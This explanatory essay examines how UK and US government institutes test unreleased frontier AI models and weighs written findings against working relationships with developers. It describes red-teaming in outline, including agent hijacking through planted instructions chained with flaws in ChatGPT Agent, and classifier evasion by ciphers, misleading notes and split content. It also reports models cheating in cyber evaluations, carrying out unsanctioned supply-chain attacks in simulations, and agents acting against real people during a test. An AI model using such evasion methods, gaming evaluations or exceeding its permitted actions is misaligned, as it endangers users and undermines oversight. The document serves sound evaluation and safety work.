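# Government testing of AI models before release: written findings, working relationships and shared know-how

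## How governments test unreleased AI models, and what testing can yield

In pre-deployment testing, people outside the company that built an AI model examine it before its release. Government bodies in Britain and the United States do this for some frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). They look for abilities that could cause large-scale damage, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They also attack the safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from giving dangerous help. Companies take part voluntarily.

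The testers write reports. They also get to know the company's engineers, develop a sense of where a safeguard is likely to fail, and sometimes see things the company shows no other outsider. People disagree about how much each of these is worth, and the answer affects what a government should protect when money, staff or goodwill runs short.

### The two institutes

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (usually shortened to UK AISI) in February 2025. The institute grew out of a Frontier AI Taskforce that had worked inside the government for about four months. Its founding mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, according to a government document that the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. The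 document also said that the institute would not declare any system safe or be responsible for any decision to release one.

The American body began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency, following a 2023 executive order by President Biden. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. CAISI is the most convenient name for all three periods. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

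CAISI's duties changed in 2025 along with its name. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. He also gave it jobs that have little to do with testing American companies' unreleased models, such as assessing foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and opposing foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome. CAISI continued to test American models under voluntary agreements.

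An institute of this size cannot employ an expert on every weapon, so in November 2024 it set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to bring in experts from other agencies. The founding members, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, included the National Security Agency and other parts of the Defense Department, the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. They contribute specialists and equipment, help design tests, and join in risk assessments and red-teaming (attacking a system, with its owner's agreement, to find its weaknesses), so a company that signs with CAISI may also deal with a nuclear laboratory.

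### What the companies have agreed to

The starting point is a statement Britain issued on 2 November 2023 as chair of the Bletchley summit. The participants in the session were ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. They recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, before and after deployment, for risks to national security, safety and society.

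The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) uses soft wording almost throughout. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in testing. They also plan to share results with other countries where this is safe and appropriate, and to "explore arrangements" for lending each other staff. The statement doesn't oblige companies to hand over their models. The UK government's press release nonetheless presented it as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging whether their models are safe. That description is fair only if judging a model's safety is separate from deciding whether to release it, because governments gained a chance to form their own view but companies still made the decision.

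UK AISI had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024. In April, the British and American governments signed a memorandum covering joint tests, shared research and staff exchanges.

Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the American institute that August. Such a memorandum records what the parties intend and usually creates no legal duty. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would work with the companies to study how to measure and reduce risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British partner. Two joint tests by the institutes became public that year, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1.

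Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remained in force in an updated form, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest official description of the new terms. CAISI may examine models before and after release, specialists from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can be done in classified settings. The classified work is an extension, since Lutnick had mentioned only unclassified evaluations in his 2025 statement. NIST also listed sharing information and "driving voluntary product improvements" among the purposes, and repeated that CAISI is to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government.

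Microsoft signed agreements with both institutes on the same day, and its account of them is mostly about methods. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), the company and the American government will jointly develop datasets, procedures and frameworks for attacking AI systems more systematically. The British agreement covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how chatbots behave with users in sensitive situations. Google DeepMind had added a research memorandum with UK AISI in December 2025.

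All of this comes from announcements. The memoranda with the companies do not appear to be public, and the news article *US to evaluate upcoming models* reported in May 2026 that the administration had not disclosed the details. Outsiders therefore cannot check how many days of access a company must provide, whether it may object to publication, or what happens if it ignores a warning. The UK government has, however, published the memorandum between the two governments as *Collaboration on the safety of AI*.

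By May 2026 CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST did not name the models or give separate counts for tests before and after release. The total shows that the arrangement is in regular use, but it gives little indication of how deep the tests went or what changed because of them.

### One test from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has described its testing procedure in more detail than CAISI has, chiefly in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024. The account is two years old and some of it described what AISI hoped to do, but the order of steps is clear enough.

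**Access.** The company gives the testers access to the model, ideally in both the version that customers will use and a "helpful only" version that has not been trained to refuse. The testers also want to switch the safeguards on and off and to train the model further themselves. If a model refuses to answer a question about a pathogen, testers can't tell how much information the model could give, and it may answer the same question next month. American testers at CAISI get similar access, as developers frequently send them models with safeguards reduced or removed.

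Along with access to the model, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for regular technical discussions with the company staff who know the model best, both before and during a test. During some tests the two sides have been in touch weekly or even daily. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (September 2025) credits Anthropic and OpenAI with supplying non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

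UK AISI protects companies' information by giving each company and each exercise a code name and limiting access to named lists of staff. Testers, in turn, want a guarantee that the company will not log their queries, because a company that can read the test questions can prepare the model for them.

**Choice of tests.** Government testers do much of the work of choosing tests before they receive the model. In 2024 UK AISI was focusing on misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on society, models that act autonomously, and the strength of safeguards. For each danger, its staff try to identify a specific way the harm could happen and design tests for the steps involved. If they are worried about misuse by amateurs, they should word the test questions as an amateur would.

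The staff then write down the method, the scoring rules, the points of comparison and a draft of the report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make. They do this partly for speed, since a release may be days away, and partly so that reviewers have time to object. They can also write guidelines in advance for getting the model to show its abilities, but they can't settle the final prompts and settings until they have access to the model.

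Many of the tests run automatically. In some, the model answers open-ended questions, and a second AI model marks the answers against a scheme written by experts. In others, the model being tested uses software tools to carry out a long task, such as finding a "flag", a piece of text hidden in a target computer system.

**Elicitation** means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. Testers rewrite prompts, adjust settings, train the model on similar tasks, or build software around it so that it can search the internet and try again after a failure. Too little elicitation makes a dangerous model look weak. But a team that tunes its prompts on the test questions will overstate the model's ability, so UK AISI keeps separate questions for practice and for scoring. In 2024, UK AISI said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to find the most that a determined attacker might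 get from a model.

In red-teaming, specialists test the model by hand. Sometimes they follow the fixed steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime. Other times they start with a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model will go toward it. Red-teaming is deeper but narrower than automated testing. UK AISI usually tries each scenario only once, which is enough to prove it can be done if the attempt succeeds, but proves little if it fails.

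How far a test goes depends on what turns up. UK AISI set out three tiers, with a worrying result in one leading to the next:

| Tier | What the testers do | When they use it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests across many areas | To spot possible concerns quickly | A few days for the tests; 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| 2, standard | Elicitation by hand, new attack strategies, some expert red-teaming | When Tier 1 suggests a relevant advance on earlier models | 1–2 weeks |
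| 3, elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes trials of whether people do a task better with the model's help | After a large jump in ability or a worrying Tier 2 result | Several weeks |

The institute called this tiered approach a pilot and an ideal. It acknowledged that if the light tests miss something, nobody will order the heavy ones. The durations of the tests also matter, because a company that offers access a week before release has in effect chosen Tier 1.

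**Report to the company.** The testers aim to deliver their findings before release, while the company can still act on them. They have to decide how much to reveal, because the engineers need enough detail to reproduce a weakness and believe it is real, but a tester who explains the whole method may have to invent a new one for the next model. Some findings involve national security, and in 2024 UK AISI was still working out how to pass those on.

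The company decides which of the problems found in testing to fix. There is evidence that companies do fix some of them. In September 2025, NIST pointed to posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described specific security improvements that resulted from work by CAISI and UK AISI (NIST, 2025). All three organizations had an interest in presenting the partnership well, but an account of a specific fix is harder to fabricate than general praise.

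Governments do not always publish their test results. In its two announcements of the company agreements, NIST did not promise that the public would see results, and CAISI stopped publishing its results during 2026. The AI Security Institute publishes assessments of individual models on its blog, including assessments of the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and was still adding new research in late October 2026, although Britain briefly lost early access that year.

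### Four things a test can leave behind

To see the different things testing can yield, suppose a government team spends two weeks on an unreleased model. The company has added a filter that blocks dangerous questions about biology. A microbiologist on the team discovers that the filter often misses a request spread over several messages.

She writes a vulnerability report that gives the steps, the number of attempts and the number that succeeded. The report is a *codified finding*, a result written down so that someone who was not present can use it. Test scores and published evaluations are also codified findings.

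By the end of the two weeks, she has also developed a feel for where the filter fails. She can usually guess whether a new request will get through, and she knows which line of attack to drop after two tries. When asked for her rule, she gives one that covers about half of what she does. The rest is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down.

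On the second Saturday the attack worked so well that she wanted to tell the company at once. A colleague gave her the phone number of the engineer in charge of the filter, who called back within the hour. She now has a *channel*, meaning a known way for named people in government and a company to reach each other quickly and get an answer.

A month later the company invites the team to examine the replacement filter, which is half built and has many flaws. A leak would help attackers bypass the filter and give journalists a story. The company shows it anyway because the team kept quiet about the previous one. *Trust* here means being willing to disclose something the other side could misuse, in the expectation that it will not.

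Now suppose that the microbiologist resigns. Her report stays in the files and is as useful as before, at least until the filter changes, but the institute loses her feel for the filter. The files also contain the engineer's phone number, though the engineer may be slower to return a stranger's call. If the company trusted her rather than the institute, the institute may lose that trust too, and the company may not know which of them it trusted until someone new asks to see something.

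Channels and trust are the easiest of the four to confuse, since a good working relationship usually has both, but either can exist without the other. The engineer might answer every call within ten minutes but explain each time that the lawyers forbid any discussion of the filter. Or the company might be willing to show its unfinished work while nobody in government knows whom to ask. Some activities are meant mainly to produce one of the four. For example, a tabletop exercise, in which the people who would handle an emergency talk through an invented one, can create a useful channel without anyone using a model.

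The four products of testing also strengthen one another. A team that the developer trusts gets the version of the model without safeguards, and so writes a better report. A careful report, handled discreetly, makes the next disclosure easier. Because of these links, it is hard to credit any one product with the whole benefit.

### What "matters mainly" can mean

Government testing of AI models before release can produce written findings and also build trust, contacts and unwritten know-how. The question of which matters more can be read in two ways, which may have different answers.

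On one reading, the most important output is the one that most reduces harm. In the hypothetical case, this is probably the vulnerability report, because it led the company to fix the flaw, which stopped people who would have exploited it.

The most important output can also mean the one whose loss would do the most harm. By that measure it is trust between the company and the government testers. Trust blocks no attack by itself, but losing it would do more harm than losing any single report. If the company's own red team would have found the same hole ten days later, the world would lose ten days of protection without the government's report. Without trust, the company would send the testers only the customer version, with all its safeguards on, two days before release, and one report after another would be thin.

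Whether written findings or working relationships are worth more can depend on the circumstances. If a law compelled companies to hand over their models, an institute could lose a good deal of trust and still have access. If no company had a competent red team of its own, each government report would be much harder to replace. The British and American arrangements are voluntary, which makes losing goodwill more damaging. That alone does not make relationships worth more than findings, because goodwill would be worth very little if it never led to a finding or a faster response.

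There are three main views on government testing. One is that written findings matter most, because a company can act on them, outsiders can check them, and they remain available after the people who produced them leave. Another is that the working relationship matters most, because access, candour and quick help in an emergency depend on people knowing each other, and a report on one model soon goes out of date. The third is that close relationships weaken testing, because an institute that needs a company's goodwill has a reason to soften its findings and may drift towards regulatory capture, where a public body serves the industry it oversees instead of the public.

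## The view that written findings are the main benefit

The case for written findings starts with the fact that an engineer repairing a safeguard needs a description of the failure precise enough to reproduce it. A friendly phone call may bring that description sooner, but the engineer still works from it.

Outsiders can also check a written result, and they can still use it after the tester has left. Once it is public, anyone can ask the company what it did about any problem it describes, and ask the government how it used its access to the model. On this view, good relationships are useful because they lead to better findings, and an institute that kept its contacts but wrote nothing down would have achieved little with its budget.

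A private report is enough for the engineer. Most of the other benefits depend on publication, and the evidence for them is more mixed.

### The attack on ChatGPT Agent

The clearest example of a private report achieving its purpose comes from July 2025, when CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer and browses websites for its user. OpenAI describes the case in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

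OpenAI gave CAISI early access, which helped the team learn how the system was built. The team later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown, fairly traditional security flaws. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have used them to remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where they were logged in.

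CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for the flaws. At first the team thought the flaws were useless, because OpenAI's other protections seemed to block any attempt to exploit them. It later found a way around those protections by adding agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads and the agent obeys them. The combined attack worked about half the time. The team reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

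(The press account in CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* has OpenAI's engineers dismissing the flaws as useless. OpenAI attributes that misjudgement to CAISI, and a reader can settle the matter only because OpenAI wrote its version down.)

The repair itself probably needed only the report. Once OpenAI's engineers had the steps, it made no difference whether they knew the people who had written them. Software companies regularly fix flaws that strangers report. Because CAISI attacked the released product, a sufficiently skilled stranger could in principle have found the same chain.

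It is harder to say what made the discovery and the quick response possible. The team had dismissed the flaws and might never have returned to them without its earlier look at the architecture. The response took one business day, which is fast and suggests that the report went straight to someone who could act on it. OpenAI doesn't say how long it would have taken to respond to a report from someone it didn't know.

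 Without a description of the attack, though, OpenAI would have had nothing to fix.

### What the institutes publish

OpenAI described the attack only in outline, so outsiders can't repeat it. The institutes give more detail in their own publications, but only about part of their work.

The joint evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in November and December 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. A year later, UK AISI had evaluated more than 30 models but had shared its results mostly with companies and the rest of government, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public analysis of trends across two years of testing. UK government officials said in an accompanying factsheet that the evidence would inform policy and guide work with developers.

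In 2026 UK AISI published detailed results on individual models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks that involve finding a hidden flag. UK AISI also tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

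UK AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the simulated one had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck on the ordinary computer network, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack the equipment. The post ends with advice on security updates, access controls and logging, which a hospital's IT manager can follow without knowing anyone at Anthropic.

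Later that spring UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the simulations and on 95 narrow cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI also found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards for a whole class of requests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the jailbreak took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged.

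On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported in its list of publications that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks corrupt software that the real target relies on. OpenAI had said in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both statements can be true, because a model can improve overall and get worse in one respect. Someone who had read only OpenAI's overview would not have known to ask about supply-chain attacks.

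CAISI's recent public evaluations are mostly of Chinese models. It published on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August. The Trump administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*), but the evaluations of Chinese models continued. The Kimi K3 assessment refers to the strongest American models only as a group, not by name.

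When anyone can download a Chinese developer's model, CAISI can test it without a friendly relationship with the developer. This helps the case for written findings, since it shows that a government can produce detailed ones without much trust or contact. But such testing is only possible after release, when it is too late to stop a dangerous model from spreading.

To learn about tests done before release, the public often has to rely on the company's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. In Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the part on external testing of the model's autonomy starts on page 44 and ends by page 46. UK AISI's separate post on the same model gives success rates,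 the number of attempts and the limits of the test.

A short summary may also leave out unfavorable details. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses exit clauses, which let a developer keep adverse findings from the public, so that readers learn only that a review took place. Reporting without this restriction is workable, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI showed when they gave the independent evaluator METR non-public information and let it publish a report without their approval.

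### What outsiders can do with them

The DeepSeek evaluation is an example of checking a developer's claims. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) found that it was about eight months behind.

CAISI reached that figure by estimating a capability, θ, for each model and a difficulty, δ, for each task. It assumed that a model solves a task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when capability and difficulty match, and chose the values that best fitted the results. On the resulting scale, each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high.

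An American agency's finding that Chinese models are inferior is reason for suspicion, especially when the agency's duties include ensuring American dominance of international standards. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up. Sceptics can examine those choices, though they can't repeat every test because two of the nine benchmarks are not fully public. Keeping those two private also makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

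Readers can also compare results from different institutes. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The AI Security Institute separately found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months before them.

Written results also let readers follow models over time. The figures below for "The Last Ones" come from UK AISI's April post, Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI (2026).

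| Model | Reported in 2026 | Full attacks in 10 attempts | Average steps completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 | not given |
| GLM-5.2 | July | not given | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 | 17 |
| Strongest American models, unnamed | July | 6 and 7 for the best two | 28.5 |

The people who ran the April test had to record what the test was and how much computing the model could use so that the comparison could be made in July, but none of them had to be present for it.

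In principle, public findings let people hold companies to account. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to measure how often companies respond to findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and other evaluators. Of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding.

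That is a poor result for anyone who expects publication to force companies to fix problems. The 86% may include problems that companies fixed quietly, because a quiet fix counts as no response. But the public can't tell a quiet fix from no fix, which is an argument for putting more in writing.

Written findings can reflect badly on governments too. UK AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its own cyber tests in July 2026. The technical paper, quoted by Willison, reports 19 instances in 122 attempts. The attempts were unsuccessful, and UK AISI knew of no real-world harm. Without the disclosure, outsiders could hardly have judged whether the institute was running its tests safely.

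There are few clear cases of publication itself changing a decision. Casper and his co-authors documented some uptake in policy for 40 of 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. The better-documented changes followed private reports. OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent before describing the attack, and it strengthened its biological safeguards after UK AISI sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Anthropic restructured its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI found a jailbreak, and the institute's published account already mentioned the updates. So there is good evidence that written findings change what companies do, but most of it concerns findings the public hadn't yet seen.

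### Senator Budd's argument for publication

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, argued for publication in a letter of 26 June 2026 to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) was responding to reports of the order to CAISI, and wrote a few weeks after an executive order set up a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities.

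He mainly argues that open findings help other researchers. American AI companies work with many outside testers, who can build on CAISI's publications. He also points to CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which he says lets developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. He accepts that the National Security Agency (NSA) has expertise the government needs, and wants it to work alongside CAISI. He asks the administration to allow CAISI's research to be published "to the extent possible".

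Senator Ted Budd's argument is about competition. The headline of his office's press release refers to maintaining "America's Competitive Edge in AI Innovation". He doesn't argue that the public needs CAISI's findings to hold American companies to account. His most specific examples concern Chinese models, and CAISI continued to publish findings on those. The phrase "to the extent possible" lets the administration decide the harder question of what CAISI should publish about an American company's unreleased model.

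Under the executive order, the NSA's director has authority over both the standards and the decision that a model meets them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside has both the expertise and the position to catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, assess the standards. That would provide an independent check without making the results public.

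### Where written findings fall short

Findings about AI models go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview could not complete the Cooling Tower test. A month later, UK AISI reported that a newer version had completed it in three of ten attempts. The institute also soon revised its estimate of how fast cyber abilities were growing. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the estimated doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and the newest models then exceeded that pace too.

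A security manager who relied on the April result in June would have underestimated the danger. Still, people can tell that the pace increased only because they have the old results for comparison. Tests can stay useful longer than the scores they produce, but they too can become outdated. UK AISI expects that simulations without defenders will soon be too easy to tell the best models apart.

Some test scores are also less reliable than they look. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also shown that measured ability changes with the amount of computing a model is allowed to use. A score reported without those details can mislead the people written findings are supposed to help, those who weren't there for the testing.

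Other findings are dangerous to publish. Publishing a working jailbreak, for example, would help attackers at least until the company blocked it. But the public can learn that a safeguard failed without learning how to defeat it. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reported that federal investigators had developed detailed attack plans despite the guardrails on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Knowing that the guardrails failed is useful to a legislator even without the plans.

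*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the company and an oversight body would receive the full report, and the public would get a structured statement of what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limitations. This seems sensible for most findings, though the public would have to trust the oversight body to notice if the statement left out something important.

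The most basic objection is that the tests can't establish whether a system is safe. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute said the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify this. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes further, arguing that companies should have to demonstrate safety, but such testing lets them proceed until someone else demonstrates a danger.

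That is a strong objection to treating a clean report as permission to release a model, but it has less force against a report of a specific failure. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time, and OpenAI didn't need a mature science of evaluation to see that it had something to fix. If the testers had found nothing, their report would have been much less useful, because readers would have had to judge how skilled the testers were, how long they had spent and how much of the system OpenAI had let them see.

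## The view that the working relationship is the main benefit

People who think the working relationship is the main benefit point out that, under a voluntary agreement, the company decides how much of a system outside testers see and how long they have to test it. Companies show more to testers they know and have found discreet, so a good report usually depends on a good relationship. The relationship also remains useful after the report is out of date, because there will be another model to test.

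The two companies with the longest record of working with CAISI have both expressed a similar view. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that continuing work with outside testers can reach further, and be worth more, than a single pre-launch evaluation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published the same day, grants that single evaluations are useful but argues that sustained work lets outsiders "develop deep system expertise" and find more complex weaknesses.

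Both statements amount to saying that longer relationships produce better findings, so someone who cares only about written findings could agree with them. To conclude that the relationship is the *main* benefit, one must also believe that it is harder to replace than the reports. The companies don't claim this. Their accounts of what happened in 2025 are the best evidence available on the point, although the companies are describing their own work.

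### How officials describe the relationship

Elizabeth Kelly, CAISI's first director, expected close cooperation from the start. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a public interview at a Washington think tank, she spoke of working "hand in glove" with companies, universities and civil society, and described the companies as "eager to work with us". She thought they had good reason to be, because a serious accident would hold back the whole industry and the government could offer expertise from defence, intelligence and health agencies. But she spoke a month before the first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so this was partly a hope.

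Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, worked at CAISI from April 2024 to January 2025. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) argued that testing suited the companies because it let them say "we are not grading our own homework" and might protect them from liability after a disaster. To his knowledge, no company had withdrawn from the voluntary arrangement by the time he left CAISI. The same incentive worried him, because a company could present a government test as a certificate of safety, and CAISI's staff repeatedly had to deny that they were certifying anything.

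In *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), Knight, a former senior policy adviser at CAISI, explained that testers who use a model as an ordinary customer would learn nothing secret about it. Pre-deployment testing can expose trade secrets, so the testers and the developer usually sign non-disclosure agreements first. She also thought that so much invention had moved into private companies that more "balance and coordination with the government" was needed.

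Knight and Reich describe a relationship that rests on self-interest and signed documents at least as much as on personal confidence. That still counts as trust in the sense used here. A company's reason for expecting the testers not to misuse a secret may be that it likes them, that they have signed a document, or that they would lose too much by misusing it.

The U.S. Department of Commerce also tried to create a channel by decree in 2025, when it made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact". The phrase appears again, after the center's next change of name, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The idea is sensible, because a company with a worrying result about pathogens shouldn't have to work out which of a dozen agencies to call.

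For a channel to work, though, a company also needs to know someone at the designated office. In spring 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the job of CAISI director after four days, according to Axios, and Chris Fall replaced him. Any company that had been counting on Burns had to start again with someone else, even though the office kept its name.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes how Britain's dealings with the companies got off to a rougher start. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised Prime Minister Rishi Sunak early access to their models, but nobody had settled what access meant. British negotiators asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and the most valuable thing these companies own. The companies refused to consider it, and relations became strained.

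The government then realised that it could do the tests it wanted through a chat interface, and it dropped the request. Officials privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. They had decided that keeping good relations with the companies mattered far more than winning the argument, since without the companies there would be nothing to test. The two sides also compromised on monitoring, agreeing that the companies would keep no logs of the government's tests and would not make individual testers identify themselves. Britain was also trusting the companies, since testers can't easily check what someone else's servers record.

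### UK AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards

In May 2025 UK AISI began attacking the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's products from helping someone make a biological weapon. The work covered ChatGPT Agent (released in July) and GPT-5 (released in August). OpenAI describes it as a continuing effort to improve the safeguards that doesn't end with any one launch.

OpenAI first gave the testers much more access than a customer gets. They received prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the company's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. They could read the written reasoning (chain of thought) of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off selected protections so the testers could test one component at a time, and disabled the system that would normally have banned their accounts.

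UK AISI's testers were looking for universal jailbreaks. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, without a fixed schedule, and the meetings included the engineers responsible for particular problems. When UK AISI's results suggested a better way to test something, OpenAI built a custom configuration for it.

UK AISI documented more than a dozen vulnerabilities in detail. OpenAI responded to some with engineering changes and to others by correcting its policy enforcement or retraining the classifiers that separate dangerous content from harmless content. It also kept a set of the universal jailbreaks and tested later versions of its monitoring against them. Testing the whole product was especially useful because it exposed configuration gaps that could let harmful material through moderation undetected.

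OpenAI reports that, in UK AISI's view, the full system was substantially stronger by the end. A universal attack was still possible, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing one.

There are two reasons not to give the relationship all the credit. Testing of OpenAI's safeguards took more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns and involved other outside partners, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from UK AISI. OpenAI also acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without the special access. Deep access therefore reveals more flaws, but the ones only an insider can find are less urgent than those an outsider might find.

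### CAISI, UK AISI and Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's work with the two institutes began with consultations and grew over about a year into continuing access. Much of the work concerned Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. CAISI and UK AISI each tested several versions of it on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release.

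Anthropic gave the testers the design of the safeguards, its own records of known vulnerabilities, and its detailed content policy, including specific requests that the system should refuse. It also supplied models at every level of protection, from none to full. The testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model, then adapt it to versions with more safeguards.

The testers could also see the classifier's scores as they worked, whereas an outside attacker learns only whether an attempt got through. A tester who sees the score can tell when a failed attempt came closer than the last one, and keep going in that direction. At critical stages the teams were in contact daily and held frequent technical sessions.

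Some of the weaknesses they found were fairly basic. Misleading notes inserted in the text could fool early classifiers, as could messages in cipher or with altered characters. Other attacks were tailored to Anthropic's defences, and split harmful material into pieces and hid them among innocent text. The testers also built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it worked universally.

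One sophisticated universal jailbreak encoded a harmful exchange so that the usual detection missed it. Anthropic's engineers concluded that the safeguards' architecture was open to a family of similar attacks, so they restructured it instead of just blocking that encoding.

Anthropic also credits the testers with questioning its assumptions about what evidence it needed, how it monitored models in use and how quickly it could respond, and with pointing out where its case was weak. This kind of advice would not appear in a vulnerability report. A company gets it from people who have watched it work for a while, though a good consultant might offer some of it after a week.

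### What repetition added

Neither company distinguishes between what came from months of contact and what a capable team could have found on a single visit. The table is an attempt to make that distinction from their descriptions.

| Finding or change | Would one visit have been enough? |
|---|---|
| Misleading notes and ciphers got past Anthropic's early classifiers | Probably. A skilled team would try such things early on |
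| Gaps in the configuration of OpenAI's product | Probably, if the visit covered the whole product |
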